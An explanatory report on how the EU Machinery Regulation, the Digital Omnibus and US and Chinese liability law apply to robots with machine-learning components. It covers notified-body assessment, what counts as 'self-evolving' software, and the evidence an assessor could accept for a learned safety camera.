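The regulation defines foreseeable misuse but not the word "foreseeable", so it leaves open whether a maker must foresee the kind of accident or its exact trigger. Anyone could predict that the arm will sometimes grip a tube badly and drop it, even if hardly anyone would have predicted that the detector fails on tinted tubes in low sun. The wording favours requiring makers to foresee the kind of accident, because the duty is to identify hazards and hazardous situations, and the section on control systems requires makers to pay particular attention to preventing pieces held by the machine from falling. A maker who argued that nobody could have known which image would make the detector fail would probably have a weak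 case. No court has ruled on this, because the requirements do not apply yet.

The sentence about learning covers only intended changes. If a policy is meant to become faster, the maker has to assess the higher speed. The sentence does not cover an unintended change, such as the policy learning to swing past the door, but the general duty to identify hazards still applies. So does a separate rule that a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A maker can meet the movement-space part of that rule without predicting what the policy will learn, by fitting a forbidden zone that the policy cannot change.

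An unplanned update requires a new assessment of the machine if it counts as a "substantial modification". To count, it must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and it must also make certain new protective measures necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Suppose an unplanned update to the policy makes the robot drop twice as many tubes. The risk has increased, but if the existing screen and spill tray are still adequate, this rule does not require anyone to reassess the cell.

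### When an outside body has to assess the machine

Most makers assess their own machines because, according to the recitals of the EU regulation, they know the design best. That reason is weaker for a learned component, because its supplier may know little about how it fails beyond what the tests revealed. In its impact assessment for the regulation, the European Commission doubted that makers could fully assess machine-learning applications before sale.

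Annex I of the regulation therefore lists two kinds of product that a maker cannot approve alone:

- safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving";
- machines with such systems built in, unless the system was already sold and assessed separately. The outside assessment then covers only those systems and not the whole machine.

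Both are in Part A of the annex. One of the legal grounds for putting a new technology there is uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods. The recitals give further reasons, including the systems' opacity and their dependence on data.

Makers of any product in Part A must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Ordinary devices that detect people, such as laser scanners, are in Part B. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), makers of Part B products can approve their own products if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially recognised as a way to meet the law.

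Neither entry in Part A covers the tube arm as it stands, because its detector and policy do the robot's work and its safety functions contain no learning. If the integrator replaced the door switch with a camera that recognises hands and stops the arm, the camera's network would perform a safety function. So would a learned detector that a humanoid relies on to stop for people. A maker can thus avoid the outside assessment by keeping learning out of safety functions, as many engineers recommend anyway.

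### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The hand camera's network would probably be frozen, meaning it learns from pictures before delivery and never changes afterwards. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether the network's behaviour qualifies.

The ordinary meaning of the words suggests it is not. A frozen network gives the same answer to the same picture every time. The recitals also exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and describe the new machines as able to learn to perform new actions.

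But that exemption also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programmed the rules the camera uses to recognise a hand. The reasons for outside assessment also apply to a frozen network, which is just as opaque and as dependent on its data as one that keeps learning. The narrow reading would also leave very little in the category, because few makers would let a safety function keep learning in service, especially since the regulation forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to danger.

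Official guidance has not settled the question. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group is drafting the Commission's guide to the regulation. In November 2025, its sub-group on AI safety functions had 41 people and planned three competing drafts by January (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). By April, positions varied so widely that the sub-group's leader had written a base text for comment, according to *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, on subjects such as vibration and seat belts. The drafting group had still not fully approved the chapter on AI. A finished chapter would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

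In the meantime, some organisations that test machines have chosen the broad reading. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* acknowledges that the term has no official definition and adopts a working one, which covers any software that uses machine learning and generalises from data, whether it is trained before or during operation. Intertek (2025) argues that the unpredictability regulators worry about comes from training, whether or not the learning continues. Both sell services to makers who need to comply, so they have a commercial interest in the broad reading, though their argument does not depend on that interest.

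The dispute matters less for a hand camera that a supplier sells separately. Even if the camera is not self-evolving, it belongs in Part B as a device that detects people. Its maker can then avoid a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards, and in April 2026 members of the Commission's expert group were concerned that existing standards only partly cover the AI requirements. The dispute matters more for a robot maker that builds its own frozen detector into its own robot, because a notified body has to assess the detector under the broad reading, while the maker could probably approve it alone under the narrow one.

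### The Digital Omnibus

Learned safety components in machines were also due to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, until *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, but only a few of its provisions apply to products covered by Section B laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. The Commission has until August 2028 to write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts,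 which are detailed rules it can adopt without a full legislative procedure. These acts must also cover quality management, log keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

The argument for the change is that two laws would otherwise have regulated the same machine. Parts of the machinery industry lobbied for simpler compliance, and lawmakers acknowledged the overlap in the recitals. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a maker should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. For a small integrator, a second set of paperwork could take time away from analysing the cell.

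Trade unions object to the interval and to the uncertainty about what will replace the old rules. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate work, and that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry over the Act's safeguards. Makers may use standards written for the AI Act during the transition, but a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one.

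One example is a forklift with a learned emergency brake. The system fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault.

The Machinery Regulation partly covers this case. If the brake's network counts as self-evolving, a notified body has to assess it, and the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions. These records are kept for a year, but only so that the maker can prove compliance when a national authority asks. The regulation gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see them. If the network is frozen and the narrow reading prevails, even the duty to record may not apply. The unions' concern is therefore strongest for frozen networks, which makers are most likely to use.

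Machinery would not have come under the high-risk rules immediately, so the interval is a smaller loss than it seems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the same law also postponed those rules for other high-risk systems. For now, workers lose the certainty that the full set of requirements will apply.

### Humanoids and legged robots

Makers of humanoid robots must meet the Machinery Regulation with little help from standards. In 2025, ISO had no published standard specifically for legged robots. Its robotics committee was drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that balance through active control, on legs or wheels. A draft does not give makers the legal benefit of a harmonised standard. They can use other solutions, but must show in the technical file that these meet the regulation's requirements.

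Several of those requirements are awkward for a robot that falls over without power. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its motors unless the work requires the power to stay on, in which case it must monitor and maintain the stop. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", so a stop that topples the robot onto someone would not comply. The machine must also be stable enough not to fall over in use.

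A humanoid's balance software may also bring it into Part A. If the robot protects people by standing still, the software that keeps it upright arguably performs a safety function, because its failure would increase the risk. If that software is a trained network, the maker might need a notified body to assess it, even if a conventional scanner detects the people. That assessment would probably be hard, since Ding and colleagues, in their work on the Unitree G1, could give no failure rate for what the robot does after it receives the stop command.

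### The United States and China

American law puts more of the duty on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A hazard that neither the employer nor the industry has recognised may fall outside this duty, which is a problem for robots with almost no accident record. No federal agency has to approve an industrial robot before sale. What a maker should have foreseen mainly comes up in lawsuits after an injury, when courts in many states consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

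China's Product Quality Law makes producers liable for injuries from defective products. A producer escapes liability by proving that the science and technology of the time could not have revealed the defect. For the tube arm, that defence would be weak if an afternoon of tests with tinted tubes would have revealed the bad grips. It would be stronger for a failure that appears once in a million picks. Both countries' liability rules apply after an injury, whereas the EU also requires a written risk assessment before the sale.

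### Evidence an assessor could accept today

An assessor who receives the hand camera has few specific standards to work from. The European Commission requested such standards three months before the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). At that meeting, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He suggested that few machines might use AI for safety yet.

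There are two technical reports, which give advice but set no requirements. IBF Solutions describes ISO/TR 22100-5, from 2021, as a first attempt to deal with machine learning in machinery. The other is ISO/IEC TR 5469, with its three classes of AI technology. An assessor could therefore start by asking the maker to justify the camera's class, and then go through the regulation's own requirements:

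| Requirement | Evidence a maker could provide | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays within its defined task and movement space | A speed limit and a forbidden zone with a performance level, outside the network's control | Limits on the task that no simple sensor can check |
| The risk assessment sets the limits of the safety function | Error rates for each listed condition, such as gloves or dim light, on pictures not used in training | Conditions that nobody listed |
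| Settings and rules do not change dangerously | Frozen weights, and a check that the installed version is the tested one | The effect of the next update |
| Data on safety decisions is recorded | A log of the pictures and the network's answers | Why the network gave an answer |
| People can correct the machine at all times | A stop, and a tested way to restore an earlier version | Whether a newly trained version makes new mistakes |

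The fourth row depends on what counts as data about a decision. At 30 pictures per second, the camera makes about 950 million decisions a year. If the log stores only "hand" or "no hand" with the time, at 100 bytes per entry, a year of entries takes up about 95 gigabytes. This log would show that the camera missed a hand but not what was in the picture. Storing every picture, at 100 kilobytes each, would take a thousand times as much space. A maker could compromise by keeping only the pictures from a few seconds before and after each door opening.

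The error rate in the second row is the hardest to establish. How much testing it takes depends on how often people need the protection. Suppose the camera has to achieve level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the technician reaches in once every eight hours, that is 125,000 reaches, so the camera may miss at most one hand in 125,000. By the 3/*n* rule, the maker needs about 375,000 varied reaches without a miss. A test rig that moves a dummy hand into view every ten seconds could complete them in about 43 days.

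That would be feasible for a supplier who sells thousands of cameras, but less so for an integrator building one cell. The assessor would still have to decide whether the dummy looks enough like a real hand, and whether the reaches are different enough to count separately. If the rig used only five gloves in one kind of light, 375,000 reaches would be weak evidence about a sixth glove.
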